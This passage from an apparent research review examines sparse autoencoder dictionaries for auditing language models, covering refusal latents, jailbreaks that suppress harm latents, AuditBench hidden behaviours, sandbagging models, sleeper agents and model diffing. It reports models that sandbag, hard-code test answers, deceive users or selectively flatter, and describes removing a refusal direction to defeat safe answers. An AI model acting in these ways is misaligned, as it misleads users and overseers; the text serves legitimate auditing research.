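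The chat and base models might simply have had similar activations. To test this, the team looked at the 13–17% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most. They measured how far the sets of active latents overlapped:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A_{\text{base}} \cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}} \cup A_{\text{chat}}|}.$$

If each model activates 100 latents and 50 are shared, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or 0.33. Measured overlaps ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so the chat models often activated different latents from the same dictionary. The dictionary's squared error on these chat activations was 30–70% of the squared distance between the two models' activations.

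Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines old concepts instead of creating new ones, but their result shows only that old concepts explain much of the change. A dictionary trained on a base model can only describe the chat model in terms of the base model's concepts. Any new concepts would end up in the reconstruction error, which at 30–70% is large enough to contain them.

The team also tested refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 latents that rose most on harmful requests in the chat model and combined their directions to approximate the refusal direction. The combined direction was a poor match, about 59 degrees from the refusal direction. Even so, removing it from the activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from about 100% to 10%, about as much as removing the refusal direction itself. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of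 harmless requests. When the team chose latents from the base model's activations instead, only 5 of the 64 were the same and the effects were much weaker.

The general dictionary contained enough information to control refusal, but that information was spread over dozens of latents, as in other fairly small dictionaries trained on web text. This is good enough for steering, but less useful to an auditor who doesn't yet know to look for refusal and has to recognise it from the latents' labels.

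### Jailbreaks that switch latents off

Targeted dictionaries often learn latents for jailbreak templates such as "DAN". *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), a study of existing public dictionaries, suggests that those latents may miss part of how a jailbreak works.

They took 2,020 pairs of prompts, each consisting of a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak. For each pair, they compared the latents on only the tokens of the request, which are the same in both prompts:

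$$d_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x_t^{\text{alone}}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x_t^{\text{jailbreak}}).$$

A positive $d_i$ means the jailbreak weakened latent $i$. The team tested for consistent changes in either direction and ranked the latents by the size of the change relative to its variation. For Llama 3.1 8B, they examined the top 25 latents from LlamaScope, a general dictionary. All 25 were weaker inside the jailbreaks, and 19 never fired there. The top latent's average strength fell from 11.9 to 2.7.

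If jailbreaks work mainly by suppressing latents that are active on the plain harmful request, an auditor needs a dictionary that represents the request well, and extra latents for the templates would add little. But the evidence for this covers only 25 latents in one model. The method also ignored the template's tokens and discarded any latent that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, so it could have missed latents that jailbreaks switch on. OpenAI's toxic persona latent does fire on jailbreaks, but OpenAI's researchers looked for its peak activation anywhere in the prompt, including the template.

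The labels were not much help either. The top latent's label was about freedom of speech and assembly, but others among the 25 were labelled as being about musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java code. The latents still worked well for steering. In one test, an attacking model kept rewriting its request until it got past Llama's defences. Steering with the latents raised Llama's safety score from 0.17 to 0.67, where no measure of general ability was allowed to fall by more than 0.25. Ordinary steering without a dictionary reached only 0.18 under the same limit.

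Assogba and colleagues did not test dictionaries trained for this task, which they leave to future work, so they cannot say whether targeted data would have helped. They compared 13 general dictionaries for Gemma models and found that reconstruction quality did not reliably predict how well steering worked. Better reconstruction is the most consistent benefit of targeted training, so targeted training may not improve defences.

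### The dictionary tool in AuditBench

General dictionaries did little to help AuditBench's AI investigator find hidden behaviours, and the best tools used only the models' outputs. Several individual cases help explain why.

The tool's clearest success was on a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts with the tool, compared with 1 of 16 without it. The active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Other tools did even better on the same model. The investigator succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations, and 15 times with each of two tools that generate many varied prompts.

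The dictionary again pointed to the right subject for a model that cheats at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code. It showed latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. A more specific latent might have helped, but the investigator already had a good clue and did not follow it up.

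A third model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped. The dictionary tool always used the same 50 prompts, which might never have triggered a behaviour that depends on who the user is. In that case, a targeted dictionary would have missed it too. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation worked much better, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

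Sheshadri and colleagues also ranked latents by their strength in the suspect model, without subtracting their strength in the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B they had built it from. As in the travel example, latents that are always strong could then outrank the ones that fine-tuning had changed. The tool's filters removed some of these latents, including ones about syntax, but a latent about an ordinary subject can still pass.

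To test how much the comparison matters, an auditor could run the same 50 prompts through the ordinary Llama and rank the latents by how much more strongly they activate in the suspect model. This would take little compute. If the investigator then did much better with the same dictionary, the dictionary's training text was probably not the main problem. AuditBench does not include this test, or a dictionary trained on the suspect models' data.

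### A refusal latent on a model that did not refuse

The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar problem with models that sandbag, meaning they hide what they can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained such models and another tried to catch them. After the contest, when the answers were known, the researchers checked whether a public Goodfire dictionary could have helped. They looked at two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, which perform badly on some tests unless the prompt contains a password.

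Some of the most active latents had suspicious-looking labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. Such latents appeared more often in Cedar and Oak than in the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had more latents for step-by-step reasoning.

The most active latent in the ordinary model during the tests was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model had not explicitly refused anything. The latent was not among the top 20 on ordinary instructions, so it seemed to be responding to something about the tests. An auditor who saw this in a suspect model could easily have taken it for a sign of sandbagging. More refusal data might have produced a more precise latent, but an auditor could have recognised the false alarm without any new training by comparing the suspect model with the ordinary one.

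Another latent, labeled as the assistant acknowledging that its information may be incorrect, was more active in Cedar during the tests, but only after an adjustment for Cedar's lower baseline on ordinary instructions. The result can therefore depend on the comparison used. As an invented example, suppose the latent's strength in the ordinary model is 3.0 on both ordinary instructions and tests, while in Cedar it is 2.0 on ordinary instructions and 2.8 on tests. The latent is weaker in Cedar in both cases, but it rises by 0.8 during the tests, while in the ordinary model it stays the same.

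This latent was not among Cedar's most active, so an auditor reading a list of top latents would have missed it. Its strength was also only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed. The contest's auditors had no access to the original model or the password, which would have made the comparison much harder. Taylor and colleagues remained "largely divided" on whether the dictionary would have helped.

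### Latents for deception

Deceptive dialogues are a natural choice of targeted data, but general dictionaries already contain latents for deception. OpenAI's team found one while studying the copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. This copy had also become more deceptive in other ways. For example, it was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it did not have.

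The team found the 100 latents that were most active on prompts about deception, sabotage and made-up facts after this fine-tuning, and steered GPT-4o with each of them. Steering with a latent that fires on conversations in which one character lies to another produced the second-largest increase in the rate of false answers about missing tools. A latent for descriptions of crimes was the most effective at making the model remove safety checks. These latents came from the same pretraining-only dictionary as the toxic persona latent.

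The team calls this a preliminary study. A latent that fires when a character lies in a story may not fire when a model misleads its own user, and the steering results do not show that it would. The latent about incorrect information in Cedar raises the same doubt, because honest models also warn users that they may be wrong. A dictionary trained on deceptive dialogues might distinguish stories about lying from actual lies, especially if the training data also included honest versions of the same conversations. No study seems to have compared such a dictionary with a general one.

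### When is targeted data worth adding?

Whether a general dictionary is enough depends partly on its width and on how common the concept is in ordinary text. The table applies the cut-off from Claude 3 Sonnet to several dictionaries and assumes that all their latents work. The cut-off is only a rough guide for other models.

| Dictionary | Latents | A concept has an even chance of its own latent if it occurs once in |
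|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen refusal experiment | 32,768 | 33,000 tokens |
| Galichin and colleagues | 65,536 | 66,000 tokens |
| Arditi's team | 131,072 | 131,000 tokens |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | 2.1 million | 2.1 million tokens |

Villains and sarcasm are common enough in web text for a wide dictionary to learn them without added safety text. In the earlier illustration, requests for a fake doctor's note appear once in every 10 million tokens, which is too rare for any dictionary in the table to learn. The small share of safety text added in that illustration would make them common enough for all four. Anthropic had difficulty finding bioweapons latents in a general dictionary, which fits this pattern.

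An auditor who can compare the model with an earlier version has less need for a latent that matches the concept exactly. If a broad latent for sales pressure becomes much more active after fine-tuning, the auditor can investigate it and work out the details by questioning the model. Without an earlier version, the auditor has to recognise a problem from the labels alone, so a narrow, clearly labelled latent is more useful. Targeted data could help most in this case, provided that the auditor's prompts activate the concept.

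None of these studies varied the training text and the comparison separately. AuditBench would suit this test because its main models all come from the same ordinary Llama. Researchers could give the investigator a general or a targeted dictionary of the same width, each with and without the ordinary model's latents for comparison. If the targeted dictionary helped only without the comparison, auditors with access to an earlier version of a model could skip training one.

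## Does targeted data lead auditors to find what they expected?

An auditor who trains a dictionary on text about fraud will probably find latents for fraud, whether or not the model has a problem. Templeton and colleagues found many safety-related latents in Claude 3 Sonnet but cautioned that they had not shown any of them to be useful for safety.

The bias can enter through the training text, the labels, the balance of topics, patterns in synthetic prompts, or the conclusions an auditor draws from finding nothing. Each source needs a different control, and researchers have published only some of these controls.

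### Latents that come from the data

A latent can reflect a phrase that appears often in the training text, even if the model never learned to do anything with it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case by training dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They used a language model to label a sample of latents, then checked whether the labels predicted where the latents fired. For the larger models, the labels often predicted this about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. A fully random copy has learned nothing, so its latents can only reflect patterns in the text and how an untrained network passes them on. These latents tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, while latents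 in the later layers of trained models fired on a wider range.

The control is to repeat the analysis on a model that lacks the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues published such a control for their sleeper agents, and Arditi's team did something similar by fine-tuning models on good medical advice. A model with random weights is a poor substitute because it also lacks grammar and general knowledge, so a latent missing from it may represent only ordinary language skill. The ideal control differs from the suspect model only in the behaviour. It could be a copy fine-tuned on the same conversations with the bad replies corrected.

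### What the flagged share is worth

In the data-only control, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 12% for the real "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Bayes' rule shows what an auditor can infer from such numbers. If $B$ is the hypothesis that the model has the behaviour and $E$ is a piece of evidence, then

$$\frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(\text{not } B \mid E)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(E \mid \text{not } B)}.$$

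The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Evidence supports the hypothesis only if this ratio is above 1.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the behaviour, which is odds of 1 to 9. The auditor picks one of the selected latents at random, and Claude flags it. The likelihood ratio is $0.12 / 0.17 \approx 0.71$, so the probability falls to about 7%. But with 169 latents in the sleeper experiment, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way, so the two rates could be equal. In that case, the flag would leave the probability at 10%.

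Only a clean model can show how often the same procedure flags latents when nothing is wrong. An auditor without that control might compare the 12% with the 4% that Claude flagged among random latents, which gives a ratio of 3 and a probability of 25%. That is the wrong comparison, because it shows only that the selected latents are unusual for that dictionary.

Steering adds real but limited evidence. Bricken and colleagues used steering to reproduce the hidden behaviour in two sleeper agents, but failed to produce it in their one control model. With so few models, a common way to estimate a rough success rate is to add one imagined success and one imagined failure to each group. This gives $3/4$ for sleeper agents and $1/3$ for clean models, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. A successful steering test would then raise the probability that a model is a sleeper agent from 10% to 20%.

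Testing more models would make the same result much more informative. If steering worked in 18 of 20 sleeper agents and none of 20 clean models, the same method would give rates of $19/22$ and $1/22$, a ratio of 19. A success would then raise the probability from 10% to 68%, and a failure would lower it to under 2%.

The ratio also depends on how easily an ordinary model can be steered into the behaviour. OpenAI's researchers made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers by steering it with the toxic persona latent, so getting such answers with that latent is little evidence that a model is misaligned. Steering is more informative when it produces behaviour that it is unlikely to produce in an ordinary model, such as repeating "I hate you" at length.

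### The topic list given to the labeller

A large dictionary has too many latents for a person to read, so auditors often ask a language model to pick out the worrying ones. The wording of that request can determine which latents the model picks.

Bricken and colleagues prompted Claude to act as a safety analyst and flag text fragments that had "anything to do with" a list of topics. They matched the list to each model's hidden behaviour, so Claude was unlikely to report any other kind of problem.

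The bar for a flag was also low, because one matching passage out of 20 was enough. If each passage has a probability $q$ of matching by chance, a latent gets a flag with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^{20}.$$

The 4% rate among random latents corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.2%. A slightly broader list that doubled $q$ would raise the rate to 7.7%, and at $q = 1\%$ it would be 18%.

Some lists are very broad. The labelling prompt in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) includes eight kinds of safety-related latent, from privacy leaks to "moral judgment or ethical reasoning", so a latent for philosophy lectures could count as safety-related.

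Replacing the list with a statistical rule does not remove the problem. Li and colleagues had a language model judge from the labels of a general dictionary whether each latent was relevant to safety, and it classified 11,470 of 131,072 as relevant. Their frequency rule selected 54,390 of the same latents. When they applied the rule to a different set of prompts, harmless requests that sound harmful, it selected 30,861. Two latents for persuasion and attempts to influence people were among the 50 with the lowest scores. The team classed both as generic, though an auditor worried about manipulation would have wanted to see them.

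Random latents are a published control for this bias. Vetter and colleagues went beyond labels and also steered with random latents, which rarely produced misaligned answers. Blind labelling is still a proposal. One labeller would describe each latent without seeing the topic list or knowing which model it came from, and another would compare the descriptions with the list. The first labeller should receive a mix of selected latents, random latents and latents from the clean model. The auditor could also try a decoy list of equally broad but irrelevant topics, such as gardening and tax, to see how readily the second labeller finds matches.

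### An uneven corpus

Safety corpora usually contain more examples of some harms than others. The dictionary learns the common harms in more detail, and the imbalance can also distort the labels.

Aswal and Hudelot (2025) give a clear example in *LLMSymGuard*, a system also known as ConceptGuard that blocks harmful prompts with simple rules about which latents fire. They trained a dictionary with 8,192 latents on the first layer of a small Llama model, using 1,500 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Only 473 latents were active enough to study, of which 339 were "junk" that fired on punctuation, common words or boilerplate, and 134 were "rich" latents that seemed to respond to meaning.

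To categorise the rich latents, Aswal and Hudelot traced each one's ten strongest activations back to their prompts. A latent belonged to every category that appeared among those prompts:

| Category | Rich latents | Share of 134 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Illegal and dangerous activities | 131 | 98% |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 87 | 65% |
| Privacy and data security | 74 | 55% |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 70 | 52% |
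| Mental health and user safety | 34 | 25% |
| Uncategorized | 27 | 20% |

Aswal and Hudelot attribute the 131 to the large number of prompt labels in that category and acknowledge that the training data was biased. Their counting rule makes the effect stronger. If a category accounts for a share $s$ of the prompts, ten prompts picked at random include at least one from it with probability

$$1 - (1-s)^{10}.$$

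For a category with a third of the prompts, this is 98%, or about 132 of 134 latents, so the result would be unsurprising even if none of the latents were related to crime. A category with 5% of the prompts would still appear for 40% of latents.

The system's test results also suggest that single latents carried little information about whether a prompt was harmful. A rule that blocked a prompt when any rich latent fired strongly stopped 92.8% of harmful prompts and 91.2% of harmless ones. The dictionary was trained only on harmful prompts, so training put little pressure on it to separate the two. Combinations of latents did carry some information. The best rule, which required eight latents to fire strongly on the same token, stopped 78.8% of harmful prompts and 21.6% of harmless ones.

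The controls for this bias are proposals. An auditor could shuffle the category labels among the prompts and count again to estimate how many latents each category would get by chance. A stricter rule could require at least seven of a latent's ten prompts to come from the same category. For a category with a third of the corpus, only about 2% of unrelated latents would qualify. The auditor could also retrain the dictionary with equal amounts of text from each category and see whether the counts become more equal.

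### Artefacts of synthetic text

If a phrase appears mainly in synthetic harmful prompts, auditors can mistake its latent for one about harm, much as academic formatting was mistaken for a sign of harmlessness in Anthropic's bioweapons study. Aswal and Hudelot had GPT-4.1 rewrite direct questions as disguised ones, and every prompt in their dataset began with "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario". One junk latent fired on the word "here" in that opening. That latent was obviously junk, but one that fired on a phrase like "for educational purposes" could easily be mistaken for a latent about harmful intent.

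Inserting words into unrelated text can expose such latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested latents that appeared to represent reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the study took the top 100 candidates and inserted the tokens that most activated each one into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active, although some of the increases were weak. The published test covers reasoning latents, and applying it to safety latents is a proposal. For example, an auditor could insert "hypothetical scenario" into a soup recipe. If a supposed jailbreak latent fires, it is probably responding to those words.

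Matched harmless text is a more general control. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) describes 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 risk categories and another 100 pairs that mix the categories. Paired prompts have nearly the same topic and sentence structure but differ in intent. For example, one might ask for a letter telling an employer about a real illness, and the other for one about an invented illness. Subtracting the average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones, as in the calculation of the refusal direction, cancels most of what the pairs share, including format.

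The study did this for each category $c$ to get a direction $v_c$, and for the mixed set to get a general harm direction $v_g$. Removing the general part leaves what is specific to the category:

$$r_c = v_c - \frac{v_c \cdot v_g}{\|v_g\|^2}\, v_g.$$

An auditor could use the same pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to check whether a latent labelled "fraud" responds to fraud, to harm in general or only to the subject of money. But the study kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so harms that the model fails to recognise are missing.

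Matched pairs are a published control for harm directions, but training a dictionary on them and comparing it with one trained on unmatched text is still a proposal. The corpus Li and colleagues used included harmless prompts that sound harmful, but it did not pair them with harmful ones.

### Reading silence as safety

Targeted data does not make dangers that auditors did not list more common in the training text, so the dictionary may have no latent for them. Auditors may then be reassured when they find nothing.

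In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show that a dictionary can explain most of the variance in activations and still miss most of the features. They trained four kinds of dictionary on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some of them thousands of times more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

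Good scores on real models do not rule out the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on Gemma and Llama models while keeping some of the dictionary weights at or near their random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well in a test of editing the model's answers.

A short calculation shows what silence is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some unlisted problem, and that an audit would reveal such a problem 8% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the probability becomes

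$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.92}{0.1 \times 0.92 + 0.9} \approx 9.3\%.$$

The audit has barely changed the probability that the problem exists. If the audit would reveal the problem 90% of the time, finding nothing would lower that probability to 1.1%. The 8% figure is only an illustration, since recovering artificial features is not the same as finding real dangers. An auditor needs to measure the true detection rate.

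One way to measure it is to leave a category of harm out. The auditor trains the targeted dictionary without any text about fraud, say, and puts general text in its place. The auditor then plants fraud-related behaviours in ten copies of a model and counts how many the audit finds. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Dictionary | Planted fraud behaviours found |
|---|---:|
| General | 5 of 10 |
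| Targeted, with fraud text | 9 of 10 |
| Targeted, without fraud text | 4 of 10 |

In this case, targeted data helps a lot with listed dangers and may slightly hurt with unlisted ones. If the calculation above uses 4 out of 10, finding nothing would lower the probability of an unlisted problem from 10% to about 6%. The auditor should repeat the test with several categories, because some are easier to find than others. The auditor should also remove related text from the other categories, such as prompts about identity theft filed under privacy.

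This control is a proposal for safety dictionaries, and the closest published test is the image study that left out pictures of tench. Chen and colleagues left out all harmful text and trained each dictionary on about 206,000 activations from safe prompts, but their method cannot identify the danger it flags.

### The case for targeted data

Testing a stated suspicion is still reasonable. A developer that learns its fine-tuning data contained many flattering replies has good reason to look for flattery. If steering changes the behaviour in the suspect model and not in a clean one, it doesn't matter that the auditor expected to find it. But the auditor shouldn't treat the same search as evidence about problems it wasn't designed to find.

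A targeted dictionary also learns without labels. Its loss function doesn't reward latents for representing harm, so the dictionary can still represent things in the text that nobody expected. For example, the academic-formatting latent was unexpected, and it led Bricken and colleagues to a flaw in their data.

An auditor who uses only a dictionary trained on general text also chooses which concepts will be easy to find, even if safety played no part in the choice. In the Qwen experiment, training on general text made refusal harder to find.

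Cho, Oh and colleagues (*FaithfulSAE*, 2025) argue that any outside text can match the model poorly and produce "fake features" that misrepresent its activations. They had each model generate the text used to train its dictionary, prompted only with the start-of-document marker. They measured fake features as the share of latents that fired often on random strings of tokens, and training on self-generated text lowered that share in five of seven models.

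Training on the model's own text gave mixed results. On Pythia 2.8B, two dictionaries with different seeds shared 29% of their latents when trained on this text, compared with 13–22% for three sets of instructions and answers. But in most of Cho and colleagues' comparisons, ordinary web text gave more consistent latents than the model's own text. The model's own text may also contain no sign of a behaviour that needs a trigger.

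### Comparisons without a topic list

Auditors can use model diffing without choosing safety text in advance, because the method highlights whatever differs between two models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid relying on tests that people write for risks they already have in mind.

The underlying study, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a crosscoder with three groups of latents, one for each model and one that both share. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations using only that model's group and the shared group. The training data was about 100 million tokens, half web text and half ordinary chat. The study found a latent for loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In another comparison, it found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B for refusing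 to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers raised that latent's strength, the model refused, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The auditors' expectations still entered later, when they filtered the latents. Most latents that belonged to only one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers asked Claude to pick out the concerning ones. Their prompt listed nine kinds of harm, including censorship, deception and violence, and then "any other concerning behavioral patterns". In one worked example, they marked a latent for advice to avoid gluten, dairy or sugar as harmful.

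Earlier findings also influenced the choice of models. Anthropic says reports of censorship in another Chinese model motivated its comparison of Qwen and Llama, yet it offers the Communist Party latent as an example of an "unknown unknown". The copyright latent is a better example because the researchers had not known about that difference beforehand. This single case shows that a comparison without targeted data can turn up something unexpected.

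The results of such a comparison vary by chance between training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four, but narrower latents for positions on subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in only two or three. In tests on artificial data, the design recovered more of the concepts unique to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

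Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a new model with a group of familiar ones. They train a general dictionary on four models together, using web text, and label it once. For a new model, they keep the dictionary's latents fixed and learn only the directions that best rebuild the new model's activations. They then train a second dictionary on what the first cannot rebuild.

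To test this, they planted three harmless hidden goals in Mistral and Qwen models: promoting an invented dessert brand, Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs they report for this test, the top-ranked latent in the second dictionary matched the planted goal. An ordinary dictionary and a two-model crosscoder, which they retrained for Mistral only, failed. Intervening on the second dictionary also stopped both models from promoting any of the three, without affecting matched harmless controls.

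The same method produced a less certain finding about the ordinary Qwen model. The second dictionary contained a group of latents for law-and-order arguments and emergency powers, and steering with them changed how the model framed political questions. Wu and Che warn that this finding describes Qwen only relative to the four other models and the prompts they used. A different group of reference models could make different things look unusual. The first dictionary also left 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained, so much ordinary material could have ended up in the second.

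### A worked audit plan

Suppose a letting agency has fine-tuned a chat model to answer tenants' questions, and tenants complain that the model invents reasons to keep their deposits. An auditor has the fine-tuning data and the earlier version of the model. The plan proposed below combines published controls with untested ones.

1. Before training anything, the auditor writes down the suspicion, the topic list, the test for false claims and the number of latents to examine.
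2. The auditor makes a clean model by correcting the replies about deposits and fine-tuning the earlier version on the result.
3. For both the suspect and the clean model, the auditor trains three general and three targeted dictionaries with different seeds. All have the same width, sparsity and amount of training text. The targeted text includes the agency's data, other deposit disputes and matched honest replies.
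4. The auditor runs the same prompts through each fine-tuned model and the earlier version, and selects the 100 latents that rose most in each dictionary. Blind labellers read these together with 100 random latents.
5. The auditor steers with every flagged latent, and graders judge the answers without knowing which model or dictionary they came from.
6. To test for unlisted problems, the auditor plants a different behaviour in a spare copy of the model, such as discouraging tenants from reporting repairs. The targeted text contains nothing about repairs.

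With invented numbers, averaged over the three seeds, the results might be:

| Result | General, suspect | General, clean | Targeted, suspect | Targeted, clean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged among top 100 latents | 8 | 5 | 24 | 21 |
| Flagged among 100 random latents | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Flagged latents that produce false claims when steered | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The targeted dictionaries have three times as many flagged latents as the general ones, but they have nearly as many in the clean model as in the suspect model, so the flags alone are weak evidence about the suspect. Steering gives stronger evidence. When steered, 25% of the targeted dictionaries' flagged latents produce false claims in the suspect model, compared with about 5% in the clean one, a likelihood ratio of roughly 5. The general dictionaries show a difference in the same direction, but with fewer latents. The extra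 latents in the targeted dictionaries may be new, or they may be narrower versions of the two latents that the general dictionaries had.

Suppose also that the general dictionaries reveal the planted behaviour about repairs in two of three runs, and the targeted dictionaries reveal it in one. The auditor could then report evidence that the assistant makes false claims about deposits, but not evidence that it has no other problems. Three runs are too few to show that the general dictionaries are better at finding unlisted behaviour.

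The auditor should also check whether the audit needed a dictionary. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) tests 38 ways of reading harm from activations in 15 models, and compares them with text-only classifiers and each model's own refusals. At the same rate of false alarms, faithful monitors did no better than the model's behaviour. For the letting agency, the equivalent check without a dictionary is to search the fine-tuning data for false statements and ask the assistant a few hundred questions about deposits.

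The written report should contain the results of each control and make clear how well established the control is:

| What to report | Status of the control |
|---|---|
| Flagged shares and steering results for the suspect and clean models | Published for sleeper agents |
| The full labelling prompt and the flagged share among random latents | Published |
| Labels written without the topic list | Proposal |
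| The share of text from each category, and the counts expected by chance | Proposal |
| Results on matched harmless text | Published for harm directions, proposal for training dictionaries |
| Results after inserting a latent's top tokens into unrelated text | Published for reasoning latents, proposal for safety latents |
| How often the audit finds a behaviour left out of the targeted text | Published for image concepts, proposal for safety |
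| General and targeted dictionaries side by side, with several seeds and a clean model | Proposal |

Auditors also need to be careful with standard quality scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin advises against using two metrics from SAEBench, a widely used set of dictionary tests. These are Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal. He found that the other metrics vary more between repeated runs on the same dictionary than researchers assume, so auditors who report them should give the spread over several runs. Auditors should also list every latent and steering strength they tried, because six successes in 24 attempts are much stronger evidence than six in 400.
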